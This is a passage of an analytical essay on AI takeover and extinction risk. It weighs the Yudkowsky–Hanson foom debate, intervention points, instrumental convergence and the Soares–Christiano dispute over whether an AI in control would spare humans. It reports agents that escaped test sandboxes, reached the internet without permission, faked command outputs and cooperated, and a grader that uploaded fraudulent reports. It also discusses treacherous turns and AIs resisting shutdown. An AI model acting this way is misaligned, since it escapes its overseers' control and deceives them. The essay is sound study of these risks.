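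AI incidents have gone unnoticed for a worryingly long time, though mostly because nobody was looking. Anthropic found one of its four incidents in August, about seven months after it happened. The July agents did try to hide what they had done. Investigators found faked command outputs in more than 7 percent of the transcripts they studied, but the fakes they saw were crude tests and easy to notice. Hiding a growing operation from intelligence agencies that are searching for it is much harder than going unnoticed in logs that no one reads, although an AI needs to hide only until it is strong enough to survive discovery.

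Power stations, chip factories and mines all depend on human workers, so an AI that killed those workers before it had robots to replace them would soon lose its electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI can get people to do things for it, as Sable does in their story. Dictators offer some support for this, since they rule by giving orders that others carry out. But a dictator's followers generally know whom they serve and expect a reward. An AI would have to find willing followers, deceive unwilling ones, or wait until companies and armies had given it control of enough machines.

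An AI might have a better chance of gaining control if it doesn't escape. A model that stays with its developer already has chips, funding and legitimate access to the people who make decisions. If it has the wrong goals and hides them well, a conspicuous escape attempt would only draw attention to it.

Most of the disagreement is about the final requirement, an advantage over everyone else. Defenders also have AI. Hugging Face used open-source models to reconstruct the July attack, and Thickstun notes that the abilities that help a model attack a network also help it find threats and build defences. An escaped copy also starts at a disadvantage, because its developer still has the original, far more computing power to run it on, and a strong reason to help catch the copy.

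This works only if the other copies don't side with the one that escaped, and the July agents cooperated to a striking degree. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, and the cooperation included agents running on two different models. But they had similar tasks and a common interest in beating the same scorer. The July records can't establish whether copies would stay loyal to one another with the world at stake.

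### One sudden winner or many competitors

The dispute over whether a single AI could outgrow everyone else goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for an AI's explosive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky's argument was that an AI able to do AI research can improve the thing that does the research. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that each improvement leads to k further improvements of the same size. If k is below 1, the gains die away, and the total comes to

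1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

times the original improvement. At k = 0.9 that is a tenfold gain, and then progress stops. If k is above 1, the gains keep growing until something else runs out, such as chips or ideas. So a modest change in ability that pushes k from 0.99 to 1.01 could turn a process that fizzles out into one that explodes. Yudkowsky also pointed to evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same layout, but only humans went to the Moon.

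Even if k is above 1, how sudden the explosion is also depends on how long each round takes. At k = 1.1, the gains double about every seven rounds. That takes about 22 months if each round requires a three-month training run, or about a week if each round is an overnight code change.

Hanson doubted that one team could discover the secret of intelligence and keep it to itself. He thought that a capable mind consists of many separate tools and stores of knowledge, which thousands of people and firms develop and trade, and that a project that cut itself off to improve in secret would fall behind those that kept trading. Extrapolating from the shifts to farming and then to industry, he suggested that the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, might come to double in weeks or months. But he expected the whole economy to speed up together, leaving no single project able to dictate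 to the rest.

A leading project's advantage depends on how long its lead is compared with the time abilities take to double. Suppose two projects improve at the same steady rate and one is three months ahead. If abilities double every year, the leader is 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If they double every month, it is 8 times as capable, and if they double every two weeks, about 90 times. Bostrom calls a lead big enough to allow complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody knows what ratio that would take. Theft, copying and staff who change employers all shorten the lead, so Hanson's case depends a good deal on how freely ideas continue to spread.

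In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares put less weight on an intelligence explosion, because they think copying and speed would be enough for an AI to gain control. Suppose that 100,000 copies of an AI each think ten times as fast as a person and never stop. They would do as many hours of work as about 4 million full-time employees. That is roughly a thousandth of the world's labour force, but far more people than do AI research at all the leading companies combined. Copying and speed would therefore give an AI a large advantage first in AI research, and over the rest of the world only if that research produced something much more capable.

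So much depends on how close AI is to doing that research without people. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though its tests were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models as low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. One would expect this both shortly before a sudden takeoff and during a gradual one, in which AI does more of the research every year while experiments and chip supply limit the pace.

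In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods, and that an AI's intelligence is not the same as its power. A brilliant system can't do much until someone gives it authority over something like a factory or a bank account. This is a good reply to anyone who equates intelligence with control, but it applies less well to an AI that takes access without permission, as the agents of 2026 did.

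If the shift is gradual, many AIs with different goals might exist at once, and they would have reason to bargain because none could ignore the others. Hanson has argued that AIs would want laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same laws could protect humans. People could also pay one AI to watch another. But a legal system can protect its members and still exclude outsiders. European settlers often respected one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leading American and Chinese AIs make a deal with each other at humanity's expense.

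A gradual shift does not guarantee that people stay in charge either. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies now look after people partly because they need their labour, taxes and consent. If AIs supplied the labour, that incentive would weaken even if no AI seized power. But this route to disempowerment would involve no escape or decisive moment, and people would have much longer to notice what was happening.

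### Chances to intervene

Critics of the extinction argument often reply that a takeover would require many steps, and that people could interrupt it at any of them. An AI would have to copy itself, raise money, recruit helpers and build things, all of which would leave traces.

Additional safeguards against a takeover help most when they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose an AI must get past five points to take control, and people have a 30 percent chance of stopping it at each. If those chances are independent, the AI gets past all five with a probability of 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. But the chances might all depend on one unknown fact, such as how well the AI can hide. Suppose it is equally likely to be so good at hiding that people have only a 1 percent chance of catching it at each point, or so clumsy that they have a 59 percent chance. The average chance at each point is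 still 30 percent, but the AI now gets past all five about 48 percent of the time.

The July attack had several such points, and people missed or mishandled the early ones. In May an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hugging Face made the first successful intervention, without knowing whose agents they were.

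Outsiders can intervene only if they know something is wrong. Booth reports that California and New York require AI companies to disclose a critical safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. So OpenAI had no legal duty to report the July attack. In the Medicare case, OpenAI notified Australia through a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

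Defenders do learn from failures. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring to all of that work. But much of this monitoring relies on other AIs, which can also misbehave. In the most recent case on OpenAI's October list, as Forlini describes it, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

Yudkowsky would object that these lessons come from AIs too weak or too careless to hide. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and moves against people only once it expects to win. If the dangerous system waits, the small failures that are supposed to warn people never happen, or happen only in less dangerous systems.

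Waiting is risky for the AI, though. Companies replace their models every few months, and a successor may have different goals, so an AI that waits may lose its chance to act. An AI that expects to be retired soon has a reason to act now, even if it is unlikely to succeed, and a failed attempt would give people a serious warning. The treacherous turn is most plausible for an AI that can pass its goals on to its successors, perhaps because it helps to train them.

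People must also be willing to act on what they see. Stopping a suspicious test delays a company's work by a few days. Shutting down a model that hospitals, banks and armies rely on disrupts far more, and the evidence against it may still be ambiguous. Intervening early is therefore least disruptive, but that is also when a system looks least threatening and the staff on call are most likely to let it run.

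Even a willing government needs time to respond, and how much it has depends on how fast AI improves, which Yudkowsky and Hanson dispute. In the 84 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email notifying Canberra, an AI whose abilities doubled every year would have become about 17 percent more capable, while one whose abilities doubled every two weeks would have become 64 times as capable.

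## Why an indifferent AI in control would kill everyone

Suppose that a misaligned AI controls the world, that every chance to intervene has passed, and that the AI is wholly indifferent to whether humans live. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that it would kill them even without a grudge, because it could use the resources they live on and because they might build a rival AI.

### Energy, heat and rivals

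Plants and animals store energy, and an AI could burn them as fuel. Soares recalls that burning the living matter on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy that the same area receives from sunlight in a day. The AI could collect that energy only once, while the Sun will shine for billions of years, so this seems a poor reason to end a civilisation.

Soares answers that the AI doesn't have to choose. It can take the Sun's energy and the biosphere's as well, so all that matters is whether living things hold more energy than it costs to extract. Let G be what the AI gains by using up the things people depend on, C what that costs it, and V the value it places on human survival. It goes ahead if

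G − C > V.

For an indifferent AI, V is zero, so any net gain from killing everyone is enough reason to do it. Starting even ten days earlier could matter to an AI that wants to spread as far as possible. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so the AI could reach slightly more of them by starting earlier.

The AI could also kill people indirectly. If it surrounded the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who disputes much of the essay in a comment below it, thinks ordinary industry is a more likely cause of death, because rapid growth would wreck the climate.

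A rough calculation shows how waste heat from AI-run industry could make Earth too hot for people. People use about 20 terawatts of power, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat. Suppose that AI-run industry draws on a source such as nuclear fusion and doubles its energy use every year. After six years, its heat would warm the surface by less than a degree. After twelve and a half years, its heat would match that from absorbed sunlight, and the average surface temperature would head towards 70°C, even without feedbacks such as extra water vapour. The AI would have some reason to stop short of that, since computers need cooling, but chips work at temperatures that kill crops and people.

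An indifferent AI might also kill people to stop them from building a rival. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be strong enough to threaten the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them, especially as they would try to evade the surveillance. One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. The AI could also keep control of the chip factories and data centres, without which nobody can build a superintelligence. So the threat of a rival gives the AI a reason to prevent people from building one, but a reason to kill them only if killing is easier than the alternatives. It may well be, because the AI would otherwise have to guard against them forever.

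Competition among several AIs would make all of this worse. Christiano points out that developing a few days faster hardly changes what the AIs can obtain as a group, but it can give one of them a much larger share. An AI that slowed down to protect the climate might therefore lose out unless its competitors did the same.

### What the critics grant

Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humanity, so even a slight concern for people would outweigh the gain. In the terms above, V would exceed G − C, although both are tiny. This offers no protection if V is exactly zero. Soares took Christiano to have accepted the argument as it applies to a wholly indifferent AI. Christiano does say that such an AI might kill people incidentally, but he considers this less likely than other routes to mass death.

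Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the same discussion, expects that some people would probably survive because AIs might be slightly kind or might get something in return for sparing them. A slightly kind AI isn't indifferent, so that possibility doesn't affect Soares's conclusion about an indifferent one. But an indifferent AI might still spare people for a reward, so Soares's conclusion also assumes that nobody will offer the AI enough in return for sparing them.

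Soares also acknowledges that the essay does not show that AIs will be indifferent. Defenders of that premise usually start from two theses about goals.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). Chess programs range from feeble to superhuman, but all are designed to win at chess. If the thesis is true, a superintelligence could want only to count grains of sand, so nobody can assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind.

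But the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for moving from this modest claim to a much stronger one about how likely hostile goals are. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts as fair the concern that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want.

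Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give reasons to seek the same means. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Together, the two theses imply that an AI might want almost anything, but will have a use for things that people need.

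### From useful power to a destroyed humanity

Bostrom moves directly from the claim that such means would be useful to the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue them. Gallow objects that a billion dollars would be useful to most people, yet few try to become billionaires, because trying would take up their time and probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that even an agent that pursues power may not pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

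In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc makes the same objection to *AI Survival Stories*, which used instrumental convergence to argue that AIs would come into conflict with humanity. The claim that power helps with most goals is much weaker than the claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is the AI's best course even if doing so destroys humanity. Svarc calls the stronger claim Instrumental Power Risk and finds no defence of it in *AI Survival Stories*. For example, a father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest.

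This is a good reply to anyone who tries to derive extinction from convergence alone. It is weaker if the AI is already assumed to be indifferent, because concern for other people is much of what keeps Thorstad from robbing the bank. But an AI that places no value on human lives might still follow a rule against killing or breaking the law, just as a clerk may follow a regulation without caring about the people it protects. Svarc includes respect for procedural norms among the goals that future AIs might have. Anyone who concludes that everyone would die must therefore assume that the AI has no such rules, as well as no concern for people.

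Svarc also argues that conflict need not end in destruction, since nation-states have competing goals and seldom exterminate each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic, but reply that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which requires roughly comparable strength. It isn't clear how people could deter a vastly more powerful AI.

This reply is strongest after a takeover, when the AI holds effectively all the power. But a lack of deterrence only removes one reason for restraint, without giving the AI a motive to attack. San Marino couldn't deter Italy, which surrounds it, yet Italy leaves it alone. Italy would gain little by conquering it, and Italians also care about the law and what other countries think. An indifferent AI would have neither of those concerns, and Soares argues that even a small gain would then be enough reason to attack.

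Cappelen and colleagues concede that the strength of convergence arguments is still under investigation, but they need the arguments only to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. They also suggest that power-seeking would be more dangerous in AIs that people treated badly, by constantly replacing them, taking the products of their labour and frustrating their goals. Such treatment could help explain why an AI would revolt, but it does less to explain why the AI would kill everyone after winning, unless it expected people to regain control.

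### If the goals were random

Gallow tests the convergence thesis mathematically. The test grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence called Sia gets her desires at random. Each way the world could turn out, W, satisfies her desires to some degree D(W). She chooses the act A with the highest expected utility,

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if she does A. The random draw favours no world over another, and knowing how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes the rest.

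In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, so if one of them is destroying humanity, there is a 50 percent chance that Sia prefers it. With more options the odds depend on the details, but Gallow proves that each of n available acts has a chance of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four. This minimum shrinks quickly as the number of acts grows, and nobody knows how many a superintelligence would consider.

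Random desires do favour some kinds of choice:

- Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to √(Σ P_A(W)²). That expression equals 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 0.5 for one with four equally likely outcomes. A wider spread gives an act a better chance of being the best available, and also of being the worst.
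- She tends to keep her options open. Suppose she sees one of ten prizes each day and must take it or wait for the next. If she is equally likely to prefer any of them, the first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she usually waits.
- She tends to keep her present desires. In a simple case, changing them commits her to one outcome, while keeping them lets her pick the better of two. If all three outcomes come from the same random draw, she keeps her desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the more general claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

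Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, technology or resources. Favouring options that lead to more choices later can even make an agent more likely to risk death. If surviving a round of Russian roulette brings further choices and the safe option ends the game, Sia is more likely to play. Even the more likely choice may be unlikely: someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that these tendencies only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

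Gallow's argument in *Instrumental Convergence?* depends heavily on the assumption that Sia, its hypothetical AI, has unrelated desires about different worlds. But an AI that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with two million better, and will need metal and energy to make them. In a discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow identified the probability distribution over desires as the place to object, and fairly asked critics which distribution they would use instead.

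*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis. It measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries open to it, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with their probabilities. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals can't do worse there and may do better, so it is more likely than not to choose the larger range. If the range is larger in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, since a living agent can always do nothing and get what would have happened if it had died. All-purpose resources such as money and energy fit it too.

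But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict every choice of an agent whose goals are unknown. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option X lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Option Y lets the agent pick one outcome to have a 3 in 12 chance, and gives each of the others a 1 in 12 chance.

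| Agent | Chance of a good outcome under X | Chance of a good outcome under Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: dislikes only one outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

The easy-to-please agent prefers X and the hard-to-please agent prefers Y, so we can't predict both choices by asking which option offers more power.

Absolute power is a special case, because an agent that can bring about any outcome it likes never does worse than it would without that ability. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents of this kind, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. But one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If each person in a group of friends would defer to anyone who suggested a pizza topping, each of them has complete power over the order. Agents compete for power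 when they want different things and refuse to give way.

This helps explain why an AI would seek control, but it explains much less about why an AI that already has control would kill people who can no longer take it back. That step still depends on the points Soares and Christiano discuss about energy, heat and the effort of guarding people.

Thorstad raises a different problem for a well-known 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved that, under most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among possible states, the agent does best by keeping its options open. It therefore tends to avoid being switched off, which their model represents as a single state with no exit. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem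 implies that most agents will go there. Either this gives engineers an easy way to make AIs harmless, or a clever agent will see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, in which case we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

### Whether a superintelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would be beyond human control assumes general intelligence, like ours but greater, while orthogonality assumes instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They argue that an AI with general intelligence should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, and that it's hard to see why an AI with only instrumental intelligence would be so dangerous. Go programs,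 for example, play far better than any human but evaluate only moves in the game.

Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved Go program that works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. The scenario requires that the program never think that some things matter more than winning at Go, but they see no principled reason why its reasoning should stop short of that thought.

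A con artist needs to understand what victims feel and care about, but doesn't need to share their concerns. A superintelligence could likewise know that people think some things matter more than Go and still want only to win. Müller and Cannon consider a version of this argument and object that moral insight without moral motivation would need its own defence, since Kant, among others, held that the two go together. But the AI may need only to predict what people will call wrong, which doesn't require moral insight in Kant's sense.

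Thorstad tried a related case on GPT-4o, by now an old model. Russell had imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this. It refused and answered that its aim would be to save lives. This is good evidence that language models can understand what is wrong with a badly stated goal. It is weaker evidence about their own goals, because a misaligned model with the same understanding could give the same answer.

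Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals, but people usually do so by weighing one thing they care about against another. An AI that wanted only to win at Go would have no other goal to weigh against winning. A real system, trained on human writing and left with many half-formed goals, would have more to weigh, and might come to care about people as a result. If so, the argument may fail because the AI doesn't stay indifferent. Müller and Cannon claim only that nobody has yet produced a sound argument, and they acknowledge that they could be wrong.

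### Goals that are small, brief or already met

Taking over the planet wouldn't help with every goal. Gallow notes that if Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) makes a similar point about time. A person who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't leave the board to raise money for better chess training. People seldom plan a century ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AIs that do.

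A short time horizon protects humans less if the AI's industry grows fast. Suppose an AI values a paperclip next year at 90 percent of one today, and its industry doubles every year. If it invests the resources for one paperclip now, it can make two next year, which it values as much as 1.8 paperclips today. At that growth rate, it will keep expanding unless it values a paperclip next year at less than half of one today. Impatience can also be dangerous. Christiano suggests that an AI that cares little about the distant future might refuse to delay its expansion into space even briefly to keep Earth habitable.

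Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI that wants exactly a million paperclips could never be quite sure it had succeeded. If it were 99.9999 percent sure, it could use the rest of the Earth to check its count and become slightly surer. It is debatable whether this promotes the AI's goal, and Sharadin contends in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what promoting a goal means. The AI would keep checking only if it cared about nothing else and the checking used up nothing it valued, so even a slight preference for saving effort would make it stop.

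Grace doubts that real AIs will maximise anything so relentlessly. A system might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, using strategic plans and business forecasts but not looking for every conceivable way to raise profits. Customers may prefer such systems, since employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

These are good reasons to expect that many AIs would never try to take over, but weaker reasons to expect that an AI that has taken over would spare people. Suppose that 90 percent of powerful AIs have limited goals and the other 10 percent have unlimited ones. If 1 percent of the first group and half of the second take over, about 85 percent of the AIs that take over have unlimited goals. A takeover is therefore evidence that the AI's ambitions were large, although an AI with a limited goal might still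 seize power, for example to stop people from interfering with it.

### Whether humans would be worth keeping

An AI that cares nothing for people might still find them useful. Optimists sometimes compare people to honeybees, which we could probably exterminate but keep because they pollinate crops and make honey. At first, an AI in control might depend on human workers in much the same way.

Soares doubts that this would last. A sufficiently capable AI could take people apart and use the material to build something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and Soares says those that no longer had economic value survived because some people like horses. Bees survive partly because nobody has built a cheaper pollinator.

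An AI that could gain from trading with people might gain more by replacing them. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, an AI that does every job better than people can still gain by leaving them the jobs where its lead is smallest. But the principle compares trading only with not trading, and the AI could also replace people. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that much land could supply around 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run more than a dozen of today's large AI chips. Once land and energy became scarce, the AI would gain from keeping a person only if that person were more useful to it than those chips.

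An AI might also keep people in case they became useful later. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow's work, suggests that eliminating humanity could reduce the AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. That would be a reason to keep some people, but not all 8.3 billion. An AI that could grow people from frozen embryos might not need to keep anyone alive.

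## Whether an AI in control might choose to spare humans

Soares's argument applies to an AI that places no value on human lives. If Christiano is right that killing everyone would gain the AI only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources, almost any value above zero could change the outcome. For comparison, the world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is about $100 and a billionth is about $100,000. Christiano thinks most human societies would give up much more than a trillionth of what they have for various odd goals, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

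### What sparing people would cost

Sunlight is the easiest part of the cost to calculate. Suppose the AI surrounds the Sun with collectors but lets Earth keep its light. Earth catches the light that falls on a disc of its own radius R, while at Earth's distance d the Sun's output has spread over a whole sphere. Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)².

With R at 6,371 km and d at 149.6 million km, that comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

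This would light the whole planet, and keeping only the people alive would take far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8.3 billion people need about 830 gigawatts from food. Even if producing the food took a hundred times that much power, the total would be about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output.

How much sunlight an AI would give up to spare Earth also depends on the design of its collectors. Because Earth moves, a rigid shell around the Sun would need a slot running all the way round. This would let out about 4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's light, nearly 100,000 times as much as Earth receives. But separate collectors could turn edge-on as Earth passed, or others further out could catch the light that missed it.

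For an AI that can travel to other stars, delay probably costs more than sunlight. Using Earth as a factory without regard for its inhabitants might let the AI launch its first probes sooner and catch more galaxies before they recede out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region that we could still affect the affectable universe, and gives it a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It holds roughly 20 billion galaxies. A probe travelling at nearly the speed of light that leaves a year late will reach about one light year less far. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost is about three times the fractional change in the radius:

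3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives a similar figure for the same loss, one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a month's delay would mean losing about one part in 60 billion, and Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth corresponds to a delay of between two days and five years. All of this assumes that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

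In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt expects that keeping people physically alive would delay the AI's industry by less than a month, and he thinks the delay would very probably be under a year. Preserving Earth's environment would take more of the AI's resources than moving people into shelters, though he thinks still less than a billionth of them. An AI that cares only very slightly about people might therefore boil the oceans but keep people alive in shelters.

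An impatient AI would lose much more by sparing humans. If it values everything 10 percent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of all it hopes to gain by nearly 1 percent. That is about 500 million times the loss from receding galaxies, and a very slight concern for people would no longer be enough to outweigh it. But Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would also have less reason to attempt a long takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

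So Christiano's estimate holds up for a patient AI without close competitors. It is harder to say whether such an AI would care even slightly about people.

### Why an AI might care slightly

Christiano begins with humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. People care a little about creatures too weak to make demands, and he estimates that humanity would give them well over a millionth of its resources. Evolution didn't select for kindness to cows, yet people show some, so a slight concern for the weak can apparently arise without anyone aiming for it. Anyone confident that AIs will devote less than a trillionth of their resources to the weak is predicting that AIs will be at least a million times less kind than people.

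Training gives AIs further chances to pick up some concern for humans. They learn from human writing, much of which is by people who care about others, and companies reward them for being helpful and considerate. Christiano adds that an AI could come to have some preference about humans in many ways, because humans made it, dealt with it for years and were important actors in its world. He expects most minds to have a jumble of preferences instead of one simple goal, which makes it more likely that at least one preference is about people. Training is also unlikely to remove a concern so slight that it almost never affects what the AI does.

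Yudkowsky has replied that human kindness grew out of peculiar circumstances, and that an AI's history contains nothing quite like them. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track exactly who owed what, and understood other people partly by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano thinks a long list of causes weakens Yudkowsky's case. Other minds will have accidents of their own, and if ten separate accidents each made people somewhat kinder, there is no obvious reason why nearly all of the accidents in other minds should make them less kind.

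Christiano accepts one argument from the other side. Humans became kind while they were fairly stupid, and evolution had little time to change this once they became powerful. But companies will keep training AIs as the AIs become more intelligent, and that training could remove their kindness if it includes enough cases in which kindness is a real handicap.

The human record is also mixed. People spend over $100 billion a year on conservation, about a thousandth of world output, but they still let species disappear that they could have saved for very little money. A general willingness to help the weak doesn't ensure that any particular creature benefits. An AI would probably give humans more attention than humans give an obscure beetle, since it would have learned most of what it knows from them. But that attention could also hurt humans, because if tiny preferences decide the outcome, one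 against people matters as much as one in their favour. Christiano's own examples include an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre and one that doesn't like humans very much.

None of this gives a reliable probability that an AI in control would spare humans. But it makes near-certainty hard to defend in either direction, because both sides are guessing how training, which nobody fully understands, will shape preferences too weak to show up in tests.

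### Whether the AI would care about the right thing

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares replies that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He means care that survives as the AI becomes more capable and reflects on what it wants. He thinks the hard part is getting the AI to care about the right thing, and that aiming for a smaller amount of care doesn't make this any easier.

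If an AI set aside a trillionth of its resources to satisfy the preferences of weaker beings, it would still have to decide what that means. It could grant people's wishes as stated, but then perhaps only the most careful would avoid ruining themselves. It could act on what they would want if they were wiser, but it would need some account of wisdom. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. Soares thinks there are very many ways to settle such questions, few of which lead to a future that people today would welcome.

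Soares also doubts that humans show the kind of concern Christiano attributes to them. He might spend $5 to satisfy the desires of every fish, but not if he could use the money to help the fish become creatures capable of friendship. He argues that people who help the weak usually also want to improve them. Likewise, an AI with some fondness for humans might prefer a version of humanity it had redesigned. Soares calls this a facsimile, and he does not count a future with only facsimiles as one in which the AI spared us.

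People are fond of dogs, but breeders have given some of them faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

Christiano answers that ordinary people who wanted to help a weaker species would ask its members what they wanted, and would try something else if the members hated the proposed help. A helper can notice that its beneficiaries object to being killed without having a theory of ideal preferences. Soares has a subtler worry, that people might agree to each change in turn and end up somewhere they would have refused to go if they had seen it at the start.

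On the narrow question of extinction, Christiano's argument is stronger than Soares's. An AI could satisfy people's preferences clumsily, or in a way that left them stunted or unrecognisable after a few generations, and they would still be alive. Most of Soares's examples show how an AI that cared slightly about people could give them a bad future without killing them. The exception is the facsimile. If the AI prefers redesigned humans to existing ones and has a use for the materials, its fondness for humans does not protect the existing ones. Whether altering people counts as killing them is partly a matter of definition. Greenblatt, for example, counts rewiring people into very different people without their consent as killing them.

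After the exchange, Soares said he now put somewhat more weight on the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them, though he wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude.

### Why a low price may not be enough

In 2024, Yudkowsky responded to a cruder version of the optimists' argument, which says that superintelligences will have no use for Earth because the solar system is so big. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion. The share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth corresponds to about $77 of that fortune. Arnault wouldn't miss $77, but he still won't send it to a stranger who asks.

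Even a rich man who gave money away at random would be unlikely to pick any particular cause. Bernard Arnault could make about 2.2 billion gifts of $77 before he ran out of money, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things to spend $77 on. So an indifferent AI would have no reason to spare Earth just because doing so would take few of its resources.

This is right, but it doesn't answer Christiano, who never claimed that an AI with no preference for people would spare them just because doing so took few resources. Yudkowsky writes that Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and that whether he wants to is nearly all that matters. He also says that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do it with about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agree that sparing humans would take few resources,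 but disagree about how likely an AI is to want to.

Yudkowsky argues that even an AI that wants too little to bother surrounding the Sun might build a more energetic AI to do its work, since that could be the option requiring the least effort. He also suggests that training might leave an AI with a hundred different drives, at least one of which could probably always use more energy. Christiano similarly expects a mind with many preferences to have some that favour people. Both could be right about the same AI. It might have a drive to acquire every star and a slight preference for keeping people alive, and the result would depend on how it weighs the two.

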